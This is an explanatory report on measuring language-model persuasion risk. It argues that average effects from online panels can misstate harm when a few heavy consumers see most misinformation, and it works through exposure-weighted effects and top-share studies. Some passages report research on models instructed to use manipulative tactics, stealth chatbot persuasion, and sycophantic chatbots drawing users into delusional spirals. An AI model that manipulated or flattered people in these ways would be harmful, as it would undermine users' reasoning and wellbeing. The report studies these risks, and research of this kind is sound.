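# Measuring the persuasion risks of language models when a few people see most of the misinformation

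## Why an average effect may not describe the people most at risk

A persuasion evaluation measures how far a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changes people's beliefs or actions. Companies, universities and government bodies run these evaluations, usually as randomised experiments, to find out whether a model could mislead large numbers of voters, patients or investors. Most evaluations summarise their results as a single figure, the average change among participants. Most participants come from online panels, where people sign up to answer surveys for pay.

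Studies of web browsing and social media find that a small minority of people see most of the false content online. On Twitter around the 2016 US election, for instance, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites, according to research that Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) review in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. An online panel may contain hardly any of those people. If they respond to a persuasive model differently from everyone else, the average effect could be misleading about the people most at risk, even when researchers run the evaluation well and report it honestly. It is not yet known whether exposure to misinformation from chatbots is concentrated in the same way.

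### The basic experiment

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used what has become the standard design. Participants first rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy stances on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then assigned them at random to a text conversation with an AI system under instructions to persuade them, to a conversation with a human persuader, or to a control condition, in which they chatted with an AI about something neutral and non-political. The persuasive conversations had a median length of six turns and 14 minutes. Afterwards participants rated the same stance again. The result is the average effect:

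average effect = mean final rating with the model − mean final rating in the control condition

The published estimate, which also adjusts for each person's first rating and for the issue, was 13.9 points across the first two studies.

Nobody can observe how far the model moved any single participant, because the same person cannot both have the conversation and not have it. But random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the conversation, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the mean of the individual effects. That mean gives each participant equal weight, whether they see false content every day or never.

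The measured effect of a chatbot depends on what the control group does. People shift their answers a little when asked twice, and talking to a chatbot may change opinions by itself. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), three quarters of participants discussed a policy proposal with a chatbot and a quarter chatted with it about travel. Half of the twelve topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, so a pleasant chat alone could have moved views on them. Other teams use a tougher comparison. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave the control group one-sided information cards to read. Their results therefore show what a model adds to slanted reading rather than to small talk.

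Researchers can also measure actions instead of ratings, as in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), where the outcomes included signing a petition and donating money. Asking people whether a message seems persuasive is a poor substitute for either kind of measure. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that such impressions rarely match real changes of mind.

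Three features of the design limit what the average can show about persuasion outside the experiment. First, the participants form a general sample, meaning that the researchers recruited them to resemble the public, or took them from a panel, without regard to how much false content they see. Second, they undergo forced exposure, meaning that the researchers assign them a conversation they might never have chosen. Chen and colleagues explain this using an older account of political persuasion, in which a person must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Most tests of language models measure only acceptance. Third, the dose, meaning the number, length and spacing of persuasive exposures, is usually a single sitting. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the effect of one conversation had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This result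 doesn't show what a conversation every week would do.

### Misinformation, exposure and belief

Experts do not fully agree on what misinformation is. In *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, Altay and colleagues (2023) asked 150 academic experts to define it. The most popular definition, chosen by 43%, was "false and misleading information". Another 30% wanted to add that it is spread unintentionally. The experts agreed that conspiracy theories and pseudoscience count as misinformation, but split over propaganda, clickbait and hyperpartisan news.

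In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) also adopt the broad definition, which includes misleading content regardless of intent. They give the example of a 2021 *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was accurate, but there was no evidence at the time that the vaccine had killed him, and the article became the most shared story on Facebook that quarter. A count of visits to known fake-news sites would miss it. In *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, Ecker and colleagues (2025) argue on similar grounds that misinformation is far from negligible under a reasonably inclusive definition.

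Exposure means an occasion on which a person sees a piece of content or takes part in a persuasive conversation. Engagement means liking, sharing or commenting. The two differ because engagement is public and most exposure is private. Budak and colleagues cite a US study of Facebook in which fake-news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that users had publicly shared 100 times or more, against 2.5% of clicks in representative data. Judging what people read by these widely shared links would have made the problem look almost three times its actual size. Belief is distinct from both exposure and engagement. Exposure can raise belief and belief can lead to sharing, but as van der Linden and colleagues note, people also share stories they know to be false, because the stories are entertaining or please their friends.

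A heavy consumer is a person in the small group with the highest exposure to false content. Studies set different cut-offs for this group, such as the top 1% or the top 10%, so the cut-off always needs to be stated. The top share is the fraction of all exposure that falls on this group. Neither term implies anything about what people in the group believe.

Persuasion, as Akbulut and colleagues use the term, covers any influence meant to change someone's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the listener can weigh. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, for example through invented urgency or by making people doubt their own perceptions. Ratings taken before and after a conversation cannot show which kind of persuasion changed a person's beliefs. When the DeepMind team told their model to use manipulative tactics, 30.3%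 of its replies on public policy contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet participants changed their minds on those topics at about the same rate in both conditions.

### Concentrated is not the same as heavy-tailed

Exposure can be concentrated without being heavy-tailed, though writers often use the two terms as synonyms. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 990 see no false articles in a year and the other ten see 100 each. The mean is one article per person, and the top 1% have all of the exposure. But those ten people are alike, so a researcher who finds three of them knows roughly what the other seven are like.

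If the ten people instead see 10, 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 40, 100 and 750 articles, the total is still 1,000, the mean is still 1, and the top 1% still see all of the articles, but one person now accounts for three quarters of the total. Without that person, the mean falls from 1 to about 0.25. A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough that a few cases can dominate the total in this way.

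Heavy-tailed and thin-tailed distributions differ in how quickly the share of people falls as exposure rises. Suppose one person in 100 sees more than 100 false articles a year. In a typical heavy-tailed distribution, one in 200 might see more than 200 and one in 400 more than 400. In a thin-tailed (exponential) distribution that also has one person in 100 above 100 articles, one in 10,000 would see more than 200 and only one in 100 million more than 400. With a heavy tail, there is nearly always someone who sees far more than anyone in the sample, and exposure varies widely even within the top 1%.

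A general sample of 1,000 would include about ten people from the top 1%, give or take six by chance, if heavy consumers join survey panels as readily as anyone else. Random assignment to two equal groups would put about five of them in the group that talks to the model. Suppose the model moves the other 990 people by 9 points each. The average effect would be 9.31 points if it moves the ten heavy consumers by 40 points, and 8.91 if it doesn't move them at all. An experiment of that size could not detect this 0.4-point difference. The comparisons in Hackenburg and colleagues, with roughly 1,000 conversations for each type of human persuader, have a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way.

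The exposure-weighted effect is the average effect per exposure, with each person weighted in proportion to how much exposure they have in real life. In the imaginary town, the ten people have all the exposure, so the exposure-weighted effect is 40 points in one case and zero in the other. The ordinary average could therefore greatly understate or overstate the risk.

### Who sees most, who is moved most, who is hurt most

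People who write about "the tail" or "vulnerable people" often conflate three groups: those who see the most false content, those who are most susceptible (a given exposure changes their beliefs the most), and those for whom a changed belief does the most damage. Total harm depends on exposure, susceptibility and the damage a changed belief does, and it is largest when the same people are high on all three.

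Age provides the clearest evidence that the people who see the most misinformation need not be the ones most easily persuaded by it. On social media, people over 65 see and share more false stories than younger adults do. They are also better at telling true headlines from false ones, a combination that van der Linden and colleagues call paradoxical and as yet unexplained. This shows that high exposure is not evidence of being easily fooled, but it doesn't prove that older people resist persuasion, because judging headlines is very different from resisting a fluent chatbot for fifteen minutes.

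A person's prior opinion also affects how far a model can move them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. The average effect was 9.4 points across everyone and 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with the model's position. Part of that gap arises because someone who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can rise by only ten points. But people who often see a false claim quite likely accept it already, in which case a model arguing for it can change little. The same people might be easily persuaded of another false claim, or persuaded to act on the one they already believe. Sometimes the data cannot separate exposure from susceptibility. Many studies find that US conservatives believe more misinformation than liberals do, but van der Linden and colleagues consider it unclear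 whether conservatives are more vulnerable to it or simply receive more of it.

According to Akbulut and colleagues, an outcome is harmful only if the influence succeeds and the new belief or behaviour works against the person's own interests. A healthy student loses nothing by believing a false claim that a common heart drug has no effect, but a patient who takes the drug may stop after reading one such article in a year of otherwise sensible reading. That patient is not a heavy consumer of misinformation and may not be especially gullible. A false belief can also harm other people, for example when somebody acts on it violently.

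Budak and colleagues treat two of these groups as one when they urge attention to the extremes, "where consumption is highest and the risk of real-world harm is greatest". They argue that effects on attitudes fade quickly, so they should build up mainly in people who are constantly exposed, and that the heaviest consumers of extremist material often held extreme views beforehand. This makes it plausible that the groups overlap, at least where the worry is violence. The argument is much weaker for harm to health or finances, which depends on a person's illness or savings, because browsing history is a poor guide to either.

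### Three routes from a model to a person

How far the website evidence applies also depends on how the model reaches people.

A model can write content that others spread. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes an operation that used AI to publish more articles on more topics, which readers found as persuasive as its earlier ones. Such content travels through the same sites, feeds and subscriptions as before. Much of the concentration there comes from people who seek out this material, so exposure should stay about as concentrated, with more articles reaching mostly the same readers. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect AI in general to reinforce existing patterns of exposure more than it transforms them, though this is a forecast.

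Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content does, while the most persuasive messages are almost never that much more persuasive than average. This finding concerns differences between pieces of content, not differences in how much people see. If a million people each see a post once, the post has enormous reach, but that doesn't make any of them a heavy consumer.

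A model can also approach people as a bot, by text message or in an online discussion. The bot's operator chooses the targets, so the browsing habits behind the website figures matter only if the operator uses them to select people. The operator might seek out people who already follow conspiracy channels, which would concentrate exposure further, or might work through a list of undecided voters who have never visited a dubious site. Cost and access limit how many people the operator can persuade. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they judged the ordinary methods much easier to scale, because the main difficulty with chatbots is getting people into the conversation.

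People may also encounter misinformation by using a chatbot themselves. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, sometimes to talk about politics, and the website evidence is least reliable as a guide to exposure by this route. People who visit fringe sites choose to go there, but someone who asks a general-purpose assistant about a vaccine may not have made such a choice and could still get a misleading answer. This might spread exposure far more evenly than on the web. But if a few people spend hours a day in long conversations that reinforce a fixed idea, exposure could be just as concentrated as on the web, though among different people. Experimental results do not easily carry over from one route to the other either. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, but the researchers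 doubted whether people would keep up such demanding conversations outside a paid survey.

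## Write down what total harm depends on

The harm that a persuasive model does through any one person is the product of exposure, susceptibility and the damage that a changed belief does:

harm through one person = x × s × c

Here x is the person's number of exposures over some period, such as a year, s is the effect of each exposure in points on a belief scale, and c, the consequence weight, is the damage each point of change causes to that person or to others. Multiplying them makes sense because there is no harm if any of the three is zero. For example, a persuasive chatbot does no harm if nobody talks to it. Jennifer Allen, who led a study of vaccine stories on Facebook, made a similar point to MIT Sloan (2024): "Potential harm results from the combination of persuasion and exposure."

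### From one person to a population

To begin with, let c be 1 for everyone, and let each further exposure move a person as far as the last one did. Mean harm per person is then the mean of x × s, which statisticians write as E[xs]. To relate it to the average effect, write each person's exposure as the population mean plus a deviation, and do the same for the effect. Then multiply out and take the mean. Deviations from a mean average to zero, so the terms that contain only one of them vanish, which leaves:

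E[xs] = E[x]E[s] + Cov(x, s)

The covariance, Cov(x, s), is the mean product of the two deviations. It is positive if people with more exposure tend to move further per exposure, negative if they tend to move less, and zero if there is neither tendency.

A forced-exposure experiment on a general sample estimates only the mean effect, E[s]. It cannot estimate mean exposure, E[x], because the researchers fix everyone's exposure at one conversation. Browsing records or usage logs might provide E[x]. But estimating the covariance requires data on exposure and effect for the same people, so the experiment cannot estimate it unless the researchers also measure what participants see in ordinary life.

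Dividing mean harm by mean exposure gives the exposure-weighted effect:

exposure-weighted effect = E[xs] / E[x] = E[s] + Cov(x, s) / E[x]

The exposure-weighted effect is a different quantity from the average effect. *A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (2024) gives the general formula, in which researchers give each kind of person a weight and then average the effects over the population. Each set of weights defines a different target population and so a different estimand, the quantity that a study sets out to estimate. Equal weights give the average effect, and weights proportional to exposure give the exposure-weighted effect. A larger sample in an ordinary experiment makes the estimate of the average effect more precise, but does not turn it into an estimate of the exposure-weighted effect.

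To measure the covariance, it is enough to know the average effect among people at each level of exposure, which random assignment within each level can provide. Researchers don't need to know how far a model moved each participant, which nobody can observe.

### A million people

Suppose a million people have a million exposures in a year, and the top 1%, the heavy consumers, have 80% of them, as on Twitter around the 2016 election. The 10,000 heavy consumers then average 80 exposures each, and the other 990,000 people average about 0.2. Each exposure moves the others by 1 point. The table gives the results for three assumptions about the heavy consumers.

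| Heavy consumers move, per exposure | Average effect | Exposure-weighted effect | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 points | 1.02 | 2.6 | 1.58 |
| 0.25 points | 0.99 | 0.4 | −0.59 |

In the first row, the average is accurate even though exposure is extremely concentrated. Heavy consumers still account for 80% of the harm, but they respond like everyone else, so a sample without any of them would give the right effect. In the second row, the average is well under half of the true effect per exposure. The third row might describe people whose views hardly change because they already believe what the model tells them, and the average is about two and a half times too high. The three averages differ by 0.03 points, which no affordable experiment could detect, while the exposure-weighted effects range from 0.4 to 2.6.

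The average can understate the exposure-weighted effect by a much larger factor than it can overstate it. If the content did not move heavy consumers at all, the exposure-weighted effect would be 0.2 points and the average would overstate it about fivefold. The overstatement could be larger only if the content pushed heavy consumers in the opposite direction. If the content moved heavy consumers 10 points per exposure, the exposure-weighted effect would be 8.2 points and the average would be 1.09.

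Real populations do not divide into two uniform groups, but the same identity covers them in another form:

exposure-weighted effect / average effect = 1 + r × (SD of x / mean of x) × (SD of s / mean of s)

Here r is the correlation between exposure and effect, and SD is the standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation of exposure is about eight times its mean. If the standard deviation of the effect is half its mean, a correlation of 0.1 would make the exposure-weighted effect 40% larger than the average effect, and a correlation of 0.25 would make it twice as large. Many social scientists would call both correlations weak, but they can matter a good deal when exposure is this uneven.

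Weighting by exposure matters much less if exposure is more even, as it may be for chatbots. If the most exposed 1% of people had only 5% of exposures and were persuaded three times as much as everyone else, the exposure-weighted effect would be 1.1 times the effect on everyone else, compared with 1.02 times for the unweighted average.

Misinformation can also do harm when its average effect is zero. If heavy consumers moved 3 points per exposure and everyone else moved 0.03 points the other way, the average effect would be almost zero, but the exposure-weighted effect would be about 2.4. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) cites a similar real case, a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect on voter turnout but did affect particular subgroups. According to the paper, research on digital platforms still concentrates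 on averages and often neglects such differences.

### The same sum with real data

Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, made a similar calculation for 139 popular news articles that circulated on Twitter in winter 2019–20. Professional fact-checkers rated 37 of them false or misleading. Within two days of each article's publication, the team asked roughly 90 Americans whether it was true. For each ideological group, they multiplied the number of Twitter users who could have seen the article by the share of that group in the survey who believed it, then added up the results. If 100 liberals and 100 conservatives could have seen an article that 40% of liberals and 10% of conservatives believe, the sum is 50.

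Of the 16.5 million potential exposures to the false articles, 5.8 million (35%) were among people likely to believe them, compared with 76% for the true articles. Most users who could have seen the false articles were not ideologically extreme, but those likely to believe them tended to be, so someone measuring only exposure would have misjudged who the believers were.

The calculation falls short of E[xs] in two ways. Tokita and colleagues measured whether people believed an article, and they say plainly that they could not tell whether reading it had changed anyone's mind. A user who had accepted the claim for years counts as a likely believer, although for that user s may be close to zero. They also assumed that belief depends only on ideology, so any tendency for the heaviest consumers within an ideological group to be more or less credulous drops out of the sum. (They counted every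 follower of a sharer as exposed, too, which makes the totals upper limits.)

Chen and colleagues' cost estimates for chatbots show how much can depend on the covariance. The team advertised conversations with a persuasive chatbot on Meta's platforms and paid $3.68 per conversation, including the cost of running the model. They assumed a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, taken from an experiment on a paid survey panel, without measuring the effect on the people they recruited. This gave a cost of $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign advertising. The estimate assumes that people who choose to talk to the chatbot respond just as panel members do. If the recruits moved only 3.5 points, the chatbot would cost $105 per persuaded voter, more than ordinary advertising.

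There was some reason to expect a difference, because the team's comparison of transcripts found panel members more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited through the advertisements. The people who responded to the advertisements were also unusual. When the advertisement offered a dollar for a conversation, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The average from a forced-exposure experiment mostly describes people who would have scrolled past. Researchers on partisan news ran into this problem earlier. *Persuading the Enemy* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues, 2019) introduced an experiment that takes people's own media choices into account to estimate effects separately for different groups of media consumers.

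### When exposures do not add up

So far we have assumed that every exposure moves a person's belief by the same amount. This cannot be right on a single 100-point scale, because eighty exposures at 3 points each would come to 240 points. The figures make sense if the exposures concern many different claims, each with its own scale. For repeated exposure to one claim, an evaluator needs the dose-response curve, which relates the total change in a person's belief to the number of exposures.

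In the earlier case, everyone moves 1 point per exposure. If exposures after the fifth have no effect, each heavy consumer moves 5 points instead of 80, for a group total of 50,000. The other 990,000 people still contribute 200,000 points if none of them sees more than five items, so the heavy consumers' share of the total falls from 80% to 20%. Epidemiologists call this kind of pattern the prevention paradox. Most cases of a disease can come from people at low risk because there are so many of them.

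Suppose instead that the first twenty exposures do nothing and each later one moves a person by 1 point. Then each heavy consumer moves 60 points, nobody else moves, and heavy consumers account for 100% of the total movement.

A test with a single conversation would mislead in both cases, even if it included plenty of heavy consumers. Among people new to the claim, it would find an effect of 1 point in the first case and none in the second. Multiplying those effects by a million exposures would give four times the real total of 250,000 points in the first case, and zero instead of 600,000 points in the second. Heavy consumers may have met the claim dozens of times before the experiment starts, in which case one more exposure would not move them at all in the first case and would move them a full point in the second. So a weak response from heavy consumers doesn't show that misinformation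 has had little effect on them, because it may have changed their minds long before the experiment.

There is decent evidence that effects level off when people see the same statement repeatedly. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed 57 young adults trivia statements up to 27 times in one sitting, and a week later asked them to rate the truth of each statement from 1 to 6. New statements averaged 3.64, those shown once 4.26, those shown nine times 4.78, and those shown 27 times 4.87. The gain from nine to 27 showings was not statistically significant. A logarithmic curve, in which each doubling of exposure adds roughly the same amount, fitted the ratings better than a straight line.

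If the example used that curve, with the first exposure still worth 1 point and about 200,000 ordinary consumers seeing one item each, 80 exposures would move a heavy consumer by about 6.3 points. Heavy consumers would then account for 24% of the total, close to the result with a limit of five.

This result may not apply directly to misinformation, because the trivia were true, obscure and of no personal importance, and nobody was trying to persuade anyone. With open persuasion, the effect of repetition might level off sooner or even reverse. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment in which a newspaper interview repeated a claim about microcredit up to seven times. Repetition itself made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief. Hassan and Barber also cite a meta-analysis of advertising in which attitudes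 improved over about ten exposures and then declined.

The larger uncertainty is whether a heavy consumer's 80 exposures repeat one claim or introduce new ones. If they cover sixteen claims five times each, a limit of five exposures per claim makes no difference, and the heavy consumers' share is 80% again. An evaluator therefore has to count exposures to each claim as well as total exposures.

Evidence on repeated persuasion by chatbots is scarcer. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla and colleagues (2026) assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and the other two used an unmodified chatbot. One of those two groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion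 by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Weeks of contact therefore need not add up to a large effect. But we can't tell from this experiment how the effect changes with the number of exposures, because the two treatments differed in style as well as length, and people who seldom brought up the policy would have had few exposures however long they used the chatbot.

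The case for a threshold comes from reports of people who develop delusions during very long conversations. According to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which extended chatbot use made people very confident in outlandish beliefs. The paper models a conversation between a perfectly rational user and a sycophantic chatbot, one biased towards agreeing with the user. In this model, even a chatbot that never lies can cause a delusional spiral by mentioning only the facts that support the user's idea. If real conversations work like this, the later stages of a long exchange could do harm that a fifteen-minute test would miss.

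The cases do not show that harm starts only above some threshold of use. They include only people who had long conversations and were harmed, with no count of those who talked just as long and were fine. Even if harm built up steadily from the first message, people would notice it mainly among heavy users. A developing delusion may also be what makes someone talk to a chatbot all day.

This last possibility affects the covariance, which this report has so far treated as fixed for a given population. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations that users submitted and found that those with certain chatbot tactics were twice as long as those without them. The tactics may not have caused the extra length, because a longer conversation also gives a tactic more chances to appear. If they did, the people a chatbot influences most would also return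 to it most, and a positive covariance would develop even if exposure and susceptibility were unrelated at the start.

### When some changes of belief do more damage

Mean harm with unequal consequences is E[cxs], and the consequence weight can matter as much as exposure does. In the first row of the table, everyone moves 1 point per exposure. Suppose that 3% of ordinary consumers have an illness for which losing a point of trust in their treatment does 100 times the usual damage, because some of them will refuse it, while the heavy consumers are all healthy. The heavy consumers' share of the harm then drops from 80% to about half. If the illness were equally common in both groups, their share would stay at 80% and only the total harm would rise.

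Violence could instead raise heavy consumers' share of the harm. Suppose ten of the 10,000 heavy consumers are liable to act violently on what they come to believe, and each has a weight of 10,000. Those ten would account for almost nine tenths of the harm in a population of a million. A random sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any of them, and that participant's belief ratings might look ordinary.

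The conspiracy theory that linked 5G phone masts to COVID-19 caused both kinds of harm. Hassan and Barber cite a survey from spring 2020 in which 5% of UK residents believed that 5G radiation was connected with the symptoms. They also report 77 attacks on masts and more than 40 on repair workers. Five per cent of UK adults is over two million people, so there was about one reported attack for every 20,000 believers. Believers in general were less likely to take precautions against the virus, a milder harm spread over far more people.

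Some of the information needed to set these weights has to come from medical or criminal records, because an experiment on beliefs cannot supply it. Part of the weighting is also a value judgement, since we can't measure how many skipped precautions are as bad as one assault. If evaluators report exposure, effect and likely consequences separately, readers can apply their own weights.

### When the average is enough

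The average effect from a general sample gives the right effect per exposure if the average response is the same at every level of exposure, or if everyone has about the same exposure, however much their responses vary. For example, an operator who sends one persuasive text message to every voter on a list creates nearly equal exposure, so an experiment on a random sample of that list would be adequate. In either case, people must also respond to the content in the experiment as they would in ordinary life.

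Estimating total harm from the effect per exposure requires two more conditions. First, either the dose-response curve must be nearly linear over the range of exposures people actually have, or the experiment must reproduce those doses. Second, the consequence weight must be unrelated to how much a person's beliefs change in total. Researchers can't check either condition from the average alone.

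Someone who only wants to compare two models needs to know less. If a new model moves every group twice as far as the old one, the average will rank them correctly even though it gets the size of the risk wrong. The ranking can be wrong if the new model has extra influence only on heavy users, for instance because it remembers earlier conversations.

An evaluator can also work backwards from the decision. Suppose a developer would add safeguards if the exposure-weighted effect reached 2 points, and the average effect in a general sample is 1 point. If the top share is 80%, heavy consumers would have to move about 2.25 points per exposure to reach that threshold. The average is then enough for this decision if there is good evidence that they move less than twice as far as other people. If the top share is 5%, they would have to move about 26 points, so much weaker evidence would be enough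 to justify relying on the average.

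## Measure how concentrated exposure is

The 80% top share in most of the examples so far comes from one study of Twitter during the 2016 US election. Other American studies put the top 1%'s share as low as 29%. At least some of this difference comes from what the researchers counted, so an evaluator who wants to use a published top share needs to know how the researchers calculated it.

### From a panel to a top share

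Researchers start by assembling a panel, a group of people whose online activity they can follow. One method is to ask members of a survey panel to install tracking software. In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023) did this with 1,151 American adults and collected 7.5 million website visits. The other method is to match voter records to public social media accounts. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) took close to two million voter registration records of people whose names were unique in their state and looked for Twitter accounts with the same name and location. They could match only about 1% of the records, which left 16,442 active accounts.

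Each method misses some people. Those who dislike being watched won't install the software, and they probably include some heavy consumers of conspiracy theories. Matching accounts to voters avoids that problem but leaves out anyone who tweets under a false name or gives no location.

The next step is to record what people see. Tracking software logs the address of every page that someone opens in a browser. Social media feeds are harder to record, because people scroll past far more posts than they click on, and outsiders cannot watch the screen. Researchers therefore reconstruct a feed by listing the accounts a person follows and collecting what those accounts posted. Grinberg and colleagues had a 10% sample of all tweets, so they multiplied their counts by ten to estimate potential exposures, meaning posts that could have appeared on the person's screen. They assumed that people see very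 roughly about 5% of these posts.

Most studies then label whole websites as trustworthy or not, using lists from fact-checkers, academics or NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. A few label individual articles.

Finally, researchers add up each person's exposures and sort people from least to most exposed. Suppose ten people see 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 6 and 90 false articles in a year. A Lorenz curve plots the running share of exposure against the running share of people. Here it stays at zero for the first five people, then reaches 4% after eight, 10% after nine and 100% after ten. If everyone saw the same number, the curve would be a straight diagonal line. The top 10% share is 90%, because one person accounts for 90 of the 100 exposures.

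The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. It is 0 when everyone has the same exposure and close to 1 when a few people have nearly all of it. For the ten people it is 0.87. Grinberg and colleagues calculated 0.96 for exposure to fake-news sites on Twitter, compared with about 0.73 for a typical random set of sites. The top share is more useful to an evaluator, because very different curves can have the same Gini coefficient, and the top 1% has an extreme share of exposure in only some of them.

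### Top shares on Twitter and the web

Grinberg and colleagues defined fake-news sources as sites that look like news outlets but lack the editorial standards that make news accurate. Between August and early December 2016, the most exposed 1% of their panel, about 164 accounts, accounted for 80% of the potential exposures to links from these sites.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, reconstructed the feeds of 1,496 survey respondents over the eight months before the same election. They counted posts from accounts run by a Russian organisation posing as Americans. The most exposed 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and the top 10% accounted for 98%. Going by the team's totals, the 15 or so people in the top 1% averaged more than 100 of these posts a day in their feeds. Yet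 the team estimated that 32 million Americans had at least one in their feeds over the eight months.

Some concentration is normal on Twitter, since some people follow many more accounts than others. In Eady and colleagues' panel, the top 1% had 24% of exposures to posts from national news media and 37% of exposures to posts from politicians. Both figures are well below the 70% for the Russian accounts.

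*The Puzzle of Misinformation*, by Zhou, Yang and González-Bailón, uses the largest web-browsing panel, which covers about 140,000 Americans during 2018 and comes from the audience measurement company Nielsen. Around 79% never opened a page on an unreliable site. About 1,400 people, or 1% of the panel, opened 100 or more and accounted for 65% of all visits to unreliable sites. For reliable news, the top 1% accounted for 43% of visits.

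In *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues tracked browsing around the 2020 and 2022 elections to measure exposure to articles about the false claim that widespread fraud decided American elections. They separated articles that questioned the claim from those that did not. The top 1% had 29% of all views of fraud-related articles in 2020 and 47% in 2022. Their shares were higher for articles that did not question the claim, which come closest to misinformation.

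| Study | What the researchers counted | Period | People | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grinberg and colleagues | Fake-news links in Twitter feeds | Aug–Dec 2016 | 16,442 | 80% |
| Eady and colleagues | Posts by Russian accounts in Twitter feeds | Apr–Nov 2016 | 1,496 | 70% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Page visits on unreliable sites | Jan–Dec 2018 | about 140,000 | 65% |
| Lavigne and colleagues | Views of articles that did not question fraud claims | Sept 2020–Jan 2021 | 1,596 | 39% |
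| Lavigne and colleagues | The same | Aug 2022–Jan 2023 | 1,518 | 54% |

In a panel of 1,500, the top 1% is 15 people, so one unusual person can move their share of total exposure by several percentage points. Small panels also tend to understate this share when exposure is heavy-tailed, because they usually miss the people with the most exposure.

Other figures measure reach, the fraction of people who see any false content. Moore and colleagues designed their study to match a 2016 study by Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, using the same survey company and the same five weeks around election day. The fraction of Americans who visited at least one untrustworthy site fell from 44.3% in 2016 to 26.2% in 2020. Those who visited any averaged 22.8 visits in 2020, down from 32.1 in 2016. *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a conference talk by Ross Dahlke,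 one of the 2020 team, gives a reach of about 16% for 2024. So roughly a quarter of adults made all of the visits in 2020 and a sixth did in 2024, but reach doesn't show how the visits were divided within those groups.

Grinberg and colleagues also cite 2016 browsing data in which the most conservative 10% of Americans made 60% of visits to fake-news sites. This group is defined by politics instead of exposure, so the most exposed 10% must have made at least 60% of the visits.

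Platforms have the best records of exposure. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) used data on every active adult user in the United States, so they didn't have to rely on volunteers or reconstruct feeds. They describe exposure as highly concentrated, with average users seeing relatively little. Lavigne and colleagues cite 2023 research on extremist YouTube channels by Annie Chen and colleagues (not the Chen and colleagues who estimated the cost of chatbot persuasion) among the work that finds exposure concentrated in small groups with extreme preferences. Budak and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their review of the field.

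### Seeing is less concentrated than sharing

The Twitter figures probably overstate how concentrated actual viewing was. The heaviest consumers in the 2016 panel typically had almost 4,700 political links a day in their feeds, or one every 18 seconds, day and night, compared with 49 for the median panel member. Following more accounts makes a feed longer without giving a person more time to read it, so people with enormous feeds probably see a smaller fraction of them. As a made-up example, if the top 1% saw 1% of their potential exposures and everyone else saw 5%, the top 1%'s share of the links people actually saw would be 44% instead of 80%. Grinberg and colleagues warn that the fraction seen is likely to vary considerably from person to person.

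Browsing logs come closer to measuring real exposure because they record pages that people opened. But Moore and colleagues found that visits to untrustworthy sites in 2020 lasted 39 seconds on average.

Sharing misinformation is more concentrated than seeing it, and people easily confuse the two. In the 2016 panel, 0.1% of members made 80% of the shares from fake-news sources. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg repeated the count with 664,391 registered voters between August and November 2020 and found that 2,107 of them (0.3%) made 80% of the fake-news shares.

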